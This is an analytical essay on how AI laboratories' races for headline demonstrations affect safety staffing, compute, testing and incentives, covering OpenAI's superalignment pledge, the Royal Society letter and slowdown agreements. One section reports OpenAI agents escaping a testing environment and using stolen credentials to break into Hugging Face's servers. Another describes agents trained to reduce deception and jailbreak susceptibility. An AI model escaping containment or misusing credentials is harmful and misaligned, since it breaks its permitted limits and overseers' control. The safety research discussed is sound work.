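In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, to use over the next four years.

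The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded, because they limited it to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its total every year, keeping the promise would have meant giving the team 20 units, which would be 20% of the total in 2023, 10% in 2024 and only 2.5% in 2026.

By most accounts, OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the share of computing power it had been promised. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about six people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for graphics cards. The pledge had three more years to run, so a slow start did not strictly break it. But OpenAI dissolved the team that month and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

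Just after resigning, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was one of the two people best placed to know how OpenAI treated the team. Two days before he left, the company had launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

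Leike, a leading safety researcher, left OpenAI but stayed in the field, joining Anthropic later that month to continue the same kind of research.

### Less time for testing

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

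OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This may be true, since automated tests can run thousands of dangerous questions through a model overnight. The number of days spent testing is therefore a crude measure of thoroughness. But automation helps less in finding abilities that nobody has thought to look for, which is presumably why the testers of GPT-4 needed two months.

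In both reports, the company was rushing to launch a product. Its mathematical results put less pressure on testing, because a laboratory can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it, so there is no launch date for tests to delay. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad score in July 2025, it said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for months, and it has not released the model behind the proofs of September and October 2026. Testing still matters for an unreleased model, because the laboratory's own staff and agents use it.

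The US government has also begun to affect when laboratories release models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its abilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about hacking. These requests created time for testing that a laboratory in a race might not have taken by itself.

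### Counting safety staff and papers

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, told *Fortune* that about half of the company's roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety had gone, leaving about 16. Their number fell while the company was growing quickly. The figures were a critic's estimate and did not include people working on everyday problems such as abusive content. The staff he counted as gone had left the company rather than moved to product teams, and several continued to work on safety elsewhere.

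Safety work grew outside OpenAI. Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. His totals include people at charities and universities and people working on policy. Although rough, they make it unlikely that competition between laboratories had shrunk the field.

Publications are a poorer guide to what laboratories do. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That is fewer than three a month from the three companies combined, one of which published hundreds of papers on all subjects in 2019. But a company may use safety research without publishing it, or publish less on every subject to protect its secrets.

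All these figures date from before the proofs of 2026, so they can't show how those proofs affected safety work. More recent reports are mostly about departures and policies. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers publicly leaving safety jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

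A merger like this may give safety researchers earlier access to new models and more computing power, or it may remove a manager who could argue against a launch. The number of people and processors assigned to safety before and after the merger would be better evidence of its effect than the new organisation chart.

Outside reviewers criticized AI companies that month. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had scored highest in a twice-yearly safety ranking, but that the industry was failing to address "existential" threats. Weaker protocols reduce oversight, but they don't show whether fewer people are doing safety work or whether a public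 feat contributed to the change.

### What safety researchers got from games

Some safety work has benefited directly from contests by reusing their test tasks. In June 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Paul Christiano, published a way to train a program when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each. A second network learned to predict these choices, and the program used the predictions as a reward.

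"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested learning from human choices on Atari games and simulated robots, which laboratories were already using to show progress in reinforcement learning. A person taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by making about 900 choices between pairs of video clips. OpenAI later applied the same idea to language models. Safety research also benefited from KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, because researchers could attack it to study how such programs fail.

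Training on people's choices also helped make ChatGPT a useful product, and ChatGPT prompted Google's code red. The work counted as safety research when Leike and Christiano did it, but it sped up the race that Leike later complained about.

### The Royal Society letter

In September 2026 several alarming events happened within ten days.

- 7–8 September: The Euler and Navier–Stokes proofs appear.
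- 9 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announces that he has left Anthropic because he fears AI could cause human extinction.
- 11 September: The Fields medallists publish their declaration on AI and mathematics.
- 16 September: 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, write to its president, Paul Nurse.

The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) quotes its main evidence. The signatories wrote that in three months, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research questions. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported almost 200 signatures by the next day, and about 500 more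 mathematicians eventually endorsed the letter. According to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, they wanted the Royal Society to publicly acknowledge an emergency and tell the government and the media.

Oxford mathematician Ben Green explained why mathematicians should speak up in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026). People often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from companies with something to sell. Green argued that he and his colleagues could see the speed of development for themselves. The 42 signatories also stated that they had no significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

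This is a good answer to the charge of hype. A number theorist can judge whether a proof in number theory is hard without relying on a company's press release. But the letter also concerns "humanity and civilisation", where the signatories have no such advantage. A program that is bad at mathematics might be harder to control than one that proves theorems. The proofs are strong evidence that abilities are growing quickly, and it is reasonable to worry that safety work won't keep up, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely AI is to escape control.

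In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Scott Aaronson gives another reason to take the proofs seriously. He recalls that 20 years ago, sceptical computer scientists said clear warning signs would appear before AI became dangerous, such as agents breaking out of containment and programs solving the Millennium Problems. He thinks these signs have now appeared, and he objects to people who respond by choosing a new one.

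Naming a warning sign in advance is useful because it makes the sign harder to explain away. But strong chess was once such a sign, and it proved misleading. The case for alarm is stronger this time because the kinds of model that solve mathematical problems can also write software and act on computers, which Deep Blue could not do.

It is hard to say how much of the wider alarm came from mathematics. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, helped by AI chief executives' calls for a slowdown. They had good reason to emphasise the resignation, since more people can understand a researcher quitting in fear than a result about fluid flow. The proofs clearly mattered more to mathematicians, because the letter cites them as evidence, but the signatories had also heard AI executives' warnings about extinction.

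### Revised forecasts

In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he had come to expect AI to surpass people sooner. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

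Patel accepts that AI has been better at settling well-defined questions in mathematics than at inventing theories. He argues that this limitation will matter less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI laboratory mainly wants a method that improves its models. If he is right, a program that can try a huge number of ideas and combine results from neighbouring fields would be even more valuable to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

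AI research has a checkable reward, as mathematics does, but checking it is sometimes slow and expensive. A computer can check a Lean proof cheaply. Because small experiments can mislead, a laboratory may have to train a large, expensive model to find out whether a new method works at full size.

Patel also has evidence from inside the laboratories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months embedded at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are more directly relevant to his forecast than any theorem is, although he says the speed of progress in mathematics was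 a very important part of what persuaded him.

Other well-informed people have seen the same feats and disagree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil. Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo over 50%, that AI will rapidly improve itself until it is more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both nevertheless think society needs a plan, so safety work does not have to wait until forecasters agree.

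Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive sooner might help safety work less than one would expect. Expecting it by 2030 gives a government a reason to pay for safety research now, but it also gives a laboratory a reason to hurry, because the prize seems close. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. In their model, this ignorance keeps teams relatively safe, and a feat that makes superintelligence look near removes some of it.

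### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

The companies handled this result differently from their proofs of famous conjectures. In November they had released rival proofs of the same theorem on the same day. This time they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. They also tightened security around their most capable models and said they were adding safeguards to stop models from helping people develop new attacks.

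Post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist attack by quantum computers, relies on different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their systems to it in several years' time. Because of the discoveries, they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems sooner. The government has called on everyone else to speed up too.

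The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official statements from 2 December whose descriptions of the danger did not quite match. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described the discoveries as a serious danger to the encryption that protects sensitive information. Both could be true if the weaknesses matter first for government secrets that must stay safe for many years, but neither statement includes this explanation.

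This is the best example so far of an ability leading to precautions. The danger was specific, a remedy already existed, and the companies' own systems were at risk. The warning about extinction has none of these advantages. Nobody can say exactly what would go wrong or adopt a standard that prevents it.

The episode also blurs the line between safety work and demonstrating ability. The companies say they test models' cryptographic skills to learn what the models can do before release, and to give defenders time to act. That is safety work, but the result also shows how powerful the models are, and the announcement is good publicity. Outsiders can't check its details. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that knowledge of the internet's weak points is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. Secrecy is still the better choice until people have replaced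 the vulnerable systems, but it leaves everyone else unable to judge how great the danger is.

### Whether alarm became staff, money or rules

Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Timothy Gowers reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman gave two reasons: he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing, and he was very worried about extinction. In early September, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed to join its advisory panel.

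Tsimerman's decision came before the Navier–Stokes proof, and he had already written a paper with Andrew Critch in 2025 on the ways AI might cause extinction, so no single feat can explain it. But his first reason suggests that AI's success in mathematics could help safety work by making other research less attractive to talented people. Gowers also mentions Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has turned to AI safety. Mathematics loses the effort that these researchers now give to safety.

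Gowers had worried more about climate change. He joined the panel because he did not know how much he should worry about AI, and then started reading about it. A few such cases show that alarm can draw people to safety work, but not how many researchers will follow or whether mathematical training will prove useful. Tsimerman concedes that an international treaty would probably do far more good.

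The Royal Society letter has led to a conference, with Green as one of its two conveners. About 300 people filled the Society's headquarters on 29 October and another 700 joined online. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind when they called for an emergency, though it may have helped people who were worrying alone find one another.

OpenAI appointed Christiano, by then a well-known safety researcher, to the board of its controlling foundation on 9 September. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by a campaign critical of the company, points out that an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general had required another independent director within a year. The alarm of that week was therefore not the reason the seat existed, though it may have influenced whom OpenAI chose or when it announced him.

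In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October that political action committees (PACs) campaigning for AI safety had become a major source of election funding. Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes strict regulation and launched with more than $100 million, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Campaign money pays for advertisements rather than safety research, and voters had many reasons besides mathematical proofs to be unhappy with AI companies.

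Hashim and Irwin report that the US government's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in hacking, biology and the control of models, and asked an official, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents. These are early steps towards rules, and the report could easily lead to none. The delayed release of GPT-5.6 had a more immediate effect, but it came before the September proofs. The government seems to act faster on a specific danger such as hacking than on a general display of intelligence.

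### How to tell displacement from slower growth

If a laboratory's safety staff doubles while the rest of the company triples, safety work has grown but makes up a smaller share of the company. The records in this table would show whether safety staff had shrunk or had only grown more slowly than the rest of the company.

| Record | If safety work was displaced | If it only grew more slowly |
|---|---|---|
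| Staff | The number falls, and some people transfer to a contest or product | The number rises by a smaller proportion than the company's total |
| Computing power | Safety projects get fewer processor-hours than before | They get more hours but a smaller share |
| Testing | Testers do less work on a comparable model | They do as much as before, although newer models can do more |
| Research | Existing projects stop | They continue, but most new projects are on other subjects |

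A laboratory would have to keep its definition of safety work constant, or it could improve its figures by relabelling staff. It should also record where departing staff went. Leike's move to Anthropic and a safety tester's move to a product team each reduce a laboratory's safety staff by one, but only the second reduces the total amount of safety work.

Monthly records of how often OpenAI refused its safety researchers' requests for computing power could help separate the effects of contests from those of products. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and tested a model on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025. If it refused many more requests before the launch than before the Olympiad, products were the main problem. If refusals rose equally before both, contests deserve some of the blame.

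Staffing plans written before a race began would also help show whether it took posts from safety work. If a laboratory had planned a safety team of 60 but reached only 40 after entering a contest, its hiring records might show that the other 20 posts had gone to the contest. Brockman's staffing plans for OpenAI can't be used this way because they did not separate safety from other work.

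## How laboratories could reward research that makes no headlines

A laboratory that rewards researchers for successful demonstrations gives them a reason to neglect work that is harder to judge, such as finding out how a system could cause harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when such a reward does more harm than good. Their result is useful for judging current proposals to change what AI laboratories reward, which range from safety targets to agreements to slow down.

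### How a bonus can make work less valuable

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, teachers paid according to test scores have a reason to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The school can't add a bonus for creative thinking because it can't measure creative thinking reliably. It can only reduce the bonus for test scores, and sometimes it should pay no bonus at all, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

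The same reasoning applies to a researcher with ten days to divide between preparing a demonstration and analysing the system's dangers. Suppose the researcher enjoys both jobs, but less with each extra day, so that the first day on either is worth 10 points to them, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The laboratory needs both jobs done, so its benefit is the number of days on one multiplied by the number of days on the other.

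| Bonus for each day on the demonstration | Days on the demonstration | Days on safety analysis | Benefit to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without a bonus, the researcher splits the time evenly. With a bonus of 4 points, a seventh day on the demonstration is worth 8 points to the researcher, while a fourth day of safety analysis is worth 7. With a bonus of 10, even the tenth day on the demonstration is worth more than the first day of safety analysis, so the laboratory pays the most of the three cases and gets the least value from the researcher's time.

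These numbers are made up, but Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result about a builder. The homeowner can see whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract has a fixed price and no bonus for finishing on time. They assume the builder will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, as most researchers probably would.

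Their theory also fits a puzzling difference in pay in the American fast-food business. People who own a franchised restaurant keep at least 90% of its sales, while managers of almost identical restaurants that belong to the chain typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A sales bonus could lead managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, because they, unlike owners, would not lose money by doing so. Researchers are in a similar position to these managers, since they gain from a successful demonstration and lose little if the system later does harm.

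A laboratory also rewards people with promotions, computing power and public credit, and the argument applies to anything a researcher wants. The laboratory can measure safety work better, assign safety work and demonstrations to different people, or reward demonstrations less.

### Safety milestones

Laboratories could make safety work more visible by giving it public milestones of its own. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a promising candidate from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. AI agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

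Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it, received a score from a separate program and read what the other agents had tried before proposing another. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, so an agent could not win by using more computing power. McCarthy had wanted a similar limit for chess tournaments.

The score depended on three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, the program calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of the results, multiplying them together and taking the appropriate root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly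 worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

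That comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents were cheap. Five of them cost $960 for the full 48 hours, or about $4 an hour each, not counting the processors they used for training.

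This is good evidence that a laboratory can set a measurable safety target and make progress towards it. But agents that trained against only one test did not find methods that worked more generally, so a laboratory that wants to reward safety milestones should use several tests of each fault and keep at least one secret.

A safety score can also rise without any safety work, a problem that Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They compared many language models on tests of safety and tests of general ability, and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the safety tests. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

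Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on general ability, and 50, 60 and 70 on a safety test, so safety rises by 5 points for every 10-point rise in ability. A new model scores 90 on ability and 72 on safety. That is a record safety score, but it is 3 points below what the trend predicts for a model of that ability. The team that built it would earn a bonus if the laboratory rewarded record scores, but not if it rewarded beating the trend.

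Users benefit if a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason. The objection is to crediting the safety team with the improvement, or to cutting that team's budget because the score is rising anyway. Chen and colleagues largely avoided the problem by comparing each small model before and after brief training.

Much safety work has no test. For example, a researcher may have to forecast how a future system could fail, or decide whether a model that said something false was trying to deceive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well people and AI models judge proposals for such research. Four experienced safety researchers read AI-written proposals on a question, rated each from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues used one pair's preferences to check the other's.

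| Preferences compared | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, where the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| As above, and with ratings at least two points apart | 77% |

Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which may be why talking helped. On the final test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would give 50%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so their results are hard to tell apart from guessing.

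One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is reasonable, and longer study might produce more agreement, but managers who award bonuses are usually in a hurry too. Even when one proposal looked much better than another, a second group of experts would have chosen the weaker-looking one almost a quarter of the time. Bonuses for good safety proposals would therefore depend partly on luck, and persuasive writers would probably win more of them than they deserved.

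Safety milestones that succeed in attracting effort could also do harm by drawing it away from dangers that nobody has a test for. A researcher with ten days for safety work can spend them improving a deception score or thinking about those dangers. A large bonus for the score would discourage the second choice, just as the demonstration bonus discouraged safety analysis. Milestones make sense for well-understood faults, but researchers who work on less understood ones need a salary and computing power that don't depend on a score.

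### Reserved computing power and staff

Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who divides many tasks between two equally able workers. The employer does best by giving one worker all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other all those that are hardest to measure. The employer can then offer the first worker a large bonus, since that worker has no unmeasured work to neglect.

Without bonuses, two researchers from the ten-day example would together do ten days of demonstration work and ten of safety analysis, for a benefit of 10 × 10, or 100. The laboratory could instead assign one researcher to each job. If a bonus then persuades the one doing demonstrations to work two extra days, the benefit rises to 12 × 10, or 120, without reducing the time spent on safety analysis.

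This is an argument for a separate safety team whose resources managers cannot take away. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should limit a worker's other activities most strictly when it can't measure the main job. They were thinking of personal business, such as a salesperson selling another company's products, but their reasoning also counts against lending safety staff to a product launch, as Google did during its "code red", because their absence would be hard to notice in any measure of output.

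OpenAI's 20% pledge was a promise of this kind, but outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping it. A laboratory could make a stronger promise by committing a share of its current processor-hours, measuring that share every quarter, and letting an outside auditor read the records of which projects used the processors. The auditor would also need to see how long jobs waited, because processors that become available only after a launch are of little use to someone who wants to test the model beforehand.

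A laboratory could still appear to keep such a promise by relabelling other work as safety research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a company with 10,000 processors reserves 1,000 for safety but includes 600 that were already doing this training. It reports 10%, but only 4% goes to safety work that it would not have done for commercial reasons. The auditor would need to agree a definition of safety work with the laboratory in advance and check a sample of projects against it.

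Separating safety work from other work has limits even if everyone is honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer may not be able to separate quantity from quality, because the same factory worker can always work faster by taking less care. The people who build an AI system also choose how carefully to work, and a safety team can only find some of their mistakes afterwards. The case for reserved resources rests mainly on theory and on the disappointing history of OpenAI's pledge, so a laboratory that tried them should publish enough for others to see whether they worked.

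### Rules on announcing results

A laboratory that can't measure safety work or separate it from other work can still make demonstrations less rewarding. Rules on announcements would do this by reducing the publicity a company gets for being first.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* recommends that professional organisations insist on publication in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. Companies could still issue press releases and blog posts, but only in support of a paper. The declaration also suggests that results from automated tools might need a human-written description of the central argument, a computer-checked proof where appropriate, or outside review before submission. Its signatories object that announcements often exaggerate what the AI did and undervalue the people whose work made it possible.

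Mathematicians' best way so far to influence the companies' decisions is through an advisory group hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the International Mathematical Union. They advise AI companies on their dealings with mathematical research, and started with OpenAI's release of results from its unreleased model. The group is not simply friendly to the companies, since another member, Martin Hairer, signed the Fields medallists' declaration, which Gowers declined to sign.

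Advice can improve how a company publishes, but the company still decides when and how much to publish. After consulting the group, OpenAI adopted rules for revising and citing its papers. It still released 722 papers at once in October, which many mathematicians found the hardest part to cope with.

Compulsory peer review would slow the companies down considerably, but it would also seriously harm everyone else. Mathematicians already lacked the time to digest the October papers, and they would have to review them too. Delay would also deprive the public of warnings. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society relied on recent proofs to argue that AI was advancing dangerously fast, and they could not have done so if the proofs had been held back a year for review.

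A more modest rule could remove the reward for haste while still letting researchers share information. For example, journals and prize committees could give equal credit to everyone who deposits a proof with a neutral body within 30 days of the first deposit. This would have given Buckmaster and Alpöge time to finish their write-up on the Euler equations without worrying about who might publish first.

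Such a rule would most influence people who care about prizes and journals. A company that mainly wants to impress customers could ignore it, just as a laboratory outside the Olympiad's official process could announce its score before a laboratory taking part in it. Journalists could probably do more than mathematicians to make the rule work, since they decide whether to run the story that day.

### Credit for explanation

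Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" academic credit similar to that for proving open problems (*If math is more than proof*, a 2026 guest post on Terence Tao's blog). Such an explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?"

A proof usually starts with definitions and must be correct at every step. In a motivated explanation, a definition appears only once the reader can see the problem it solves. The writer may begin with a natural idea that is wrong, find where it fails and repair it. The physicist Michael Nielsen calls this "discovery fiction" because it describes how someone could have found the idea, even if nobody found it that way.

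AlphaGo's rule for choosing which move to explore is a good candidate for a step-by-step explanation. If the program always explored the move with the best average result so far, a good move that did badly on its first try would never get another chance. So the program adds to each move's average a bonus that shrinks each time it explores that move. With this bonus alone, the program would waste time on bad moves that are also unexplored, so it multiplies the bonus by the policy network's estimate of how promising the move is. These steps give a reader a fair idea of why the formula looks as it does, which the formula alone doesn't provide.

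Sanderson admits that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". In place of a computer check, he suggests asking whether the reader can see where each new idea came from. He says the answer is close enough to yes or no for practical purposes. That may be optimistic, given how often safety researchers disagreed about proposals in their own field. But academic hiring committees already have to judge a proof's importance, which no computer can check either.

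Gowers's experience with *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics* is the best evidence that mathematics gives too little credit for such work. He estimated that editing this guide to the subject took about half his working time for around five years. He said his Fields Medal made him feel freer to take on the project, and that without the medal he probably would not have been offered it. Sanderson thinks it is a shame that anyone should need a Fields Medal to justify such work. He acknowledges that his proposal would raise the status of his own work, though his career does not depend on academic credit.

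The proposal is addressed to mathematicians, but AI companies could adopt it too. OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise efforts to understand its proofs. It could pay them and credit them as prominently as the people who ran the model. It could do the same for staff who explain why a training method works or why a model failed.

AI may weaken this proposal before anyone adopts it. If models learn to write good motivated explanations, a company could mass-produce them too, and crediting explanations would have the same problem as crediting proofs. An explanation can also be pleasant to read but misleading, so anyone awarding credit for one should check whether readers can solve a new problem afterwards.

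### Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators can find things that a company has little reason to look for, but only if employees can talk freely to the evaluators. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 has put that freedom in doubt.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October,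 the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure people can still monitor advanced AI. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

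The published facts are not enough to tell who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. A company can also enforce a vague rule more strictly against people whose warnings are inconvenient. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the rule and describing the type of information without revealing the information.

The effect on other employees may be bad either way. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. This is their own impression, but it is plausible. An employee gains little personally from speaking frankly with an evaluator, and if doing so seems to carry even a 5% chance of losing their job, many will say only what they have to.

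Clearer rules would help companies as well as employees. Before an investigation starts, the laboratory and the evaluator could agree in writing on which subjects staff may discuss, who can approve exceptions and how to appeal to someone outside management. The Leiden signatories want companies that work with mathematicians to respect employees' freedom to speak openly about corporate policies. Protection for talking to an evaluator could be narrower. An evaluator can promise to keep a security flaw secret until the company has fixed it, whereas a public post would help attackers.

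The evaluator also needs some independence. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited it, and an organisation that depends on invitations has a reason not to offend the companies that invite it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes Dario Amodei's proposal that the US government require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. This requirement would reduce evaluators' dependence on invitations.

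Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first charge has some merit. Tests that cost $10 million would take a tenth of the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year, but a thousandth of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. The government could avoid much of this burden on smaller companies by testing only the most capable models or by paying for the tests itself. Neither would guarantee good tests, and companies might treat a pass as permission to stop looking for problems.

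### Agreements to slow down

One laboratory has little reason to give up demonstrations if its rivals will overtake it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, two teams can both do better by agreeing to take full precautions, though each then has a reason to cheat. Amodei similarly wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a passage that Lockwood quotes, that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks". He believed that legislation was the only solution.

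By September 2026 he was also asking for cooperation between companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down and strengthen its safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that an agreement to keep AI progress slower than it would be under competition is illegal, because customers get less for their money. As further evidence of coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories said they were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

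The plaintiffs object to private agreements between rivals. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't oppose a company slowing down by itself or companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that leaving safety to such agreements "could kill us all", so the case is not simply an argument for going faster.

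The plaintiffs have identified a real danger, since companies that agree to slow down for safety could also use the agreement to avoid expensive competition. But their evidence, as Huamani describes it, consists largely of public statements. Four executives can say that slowing down is a good idea without agreeing with each other to do it. The plaintiffs will have a much stronger case if they find private messages that set dates or limits.

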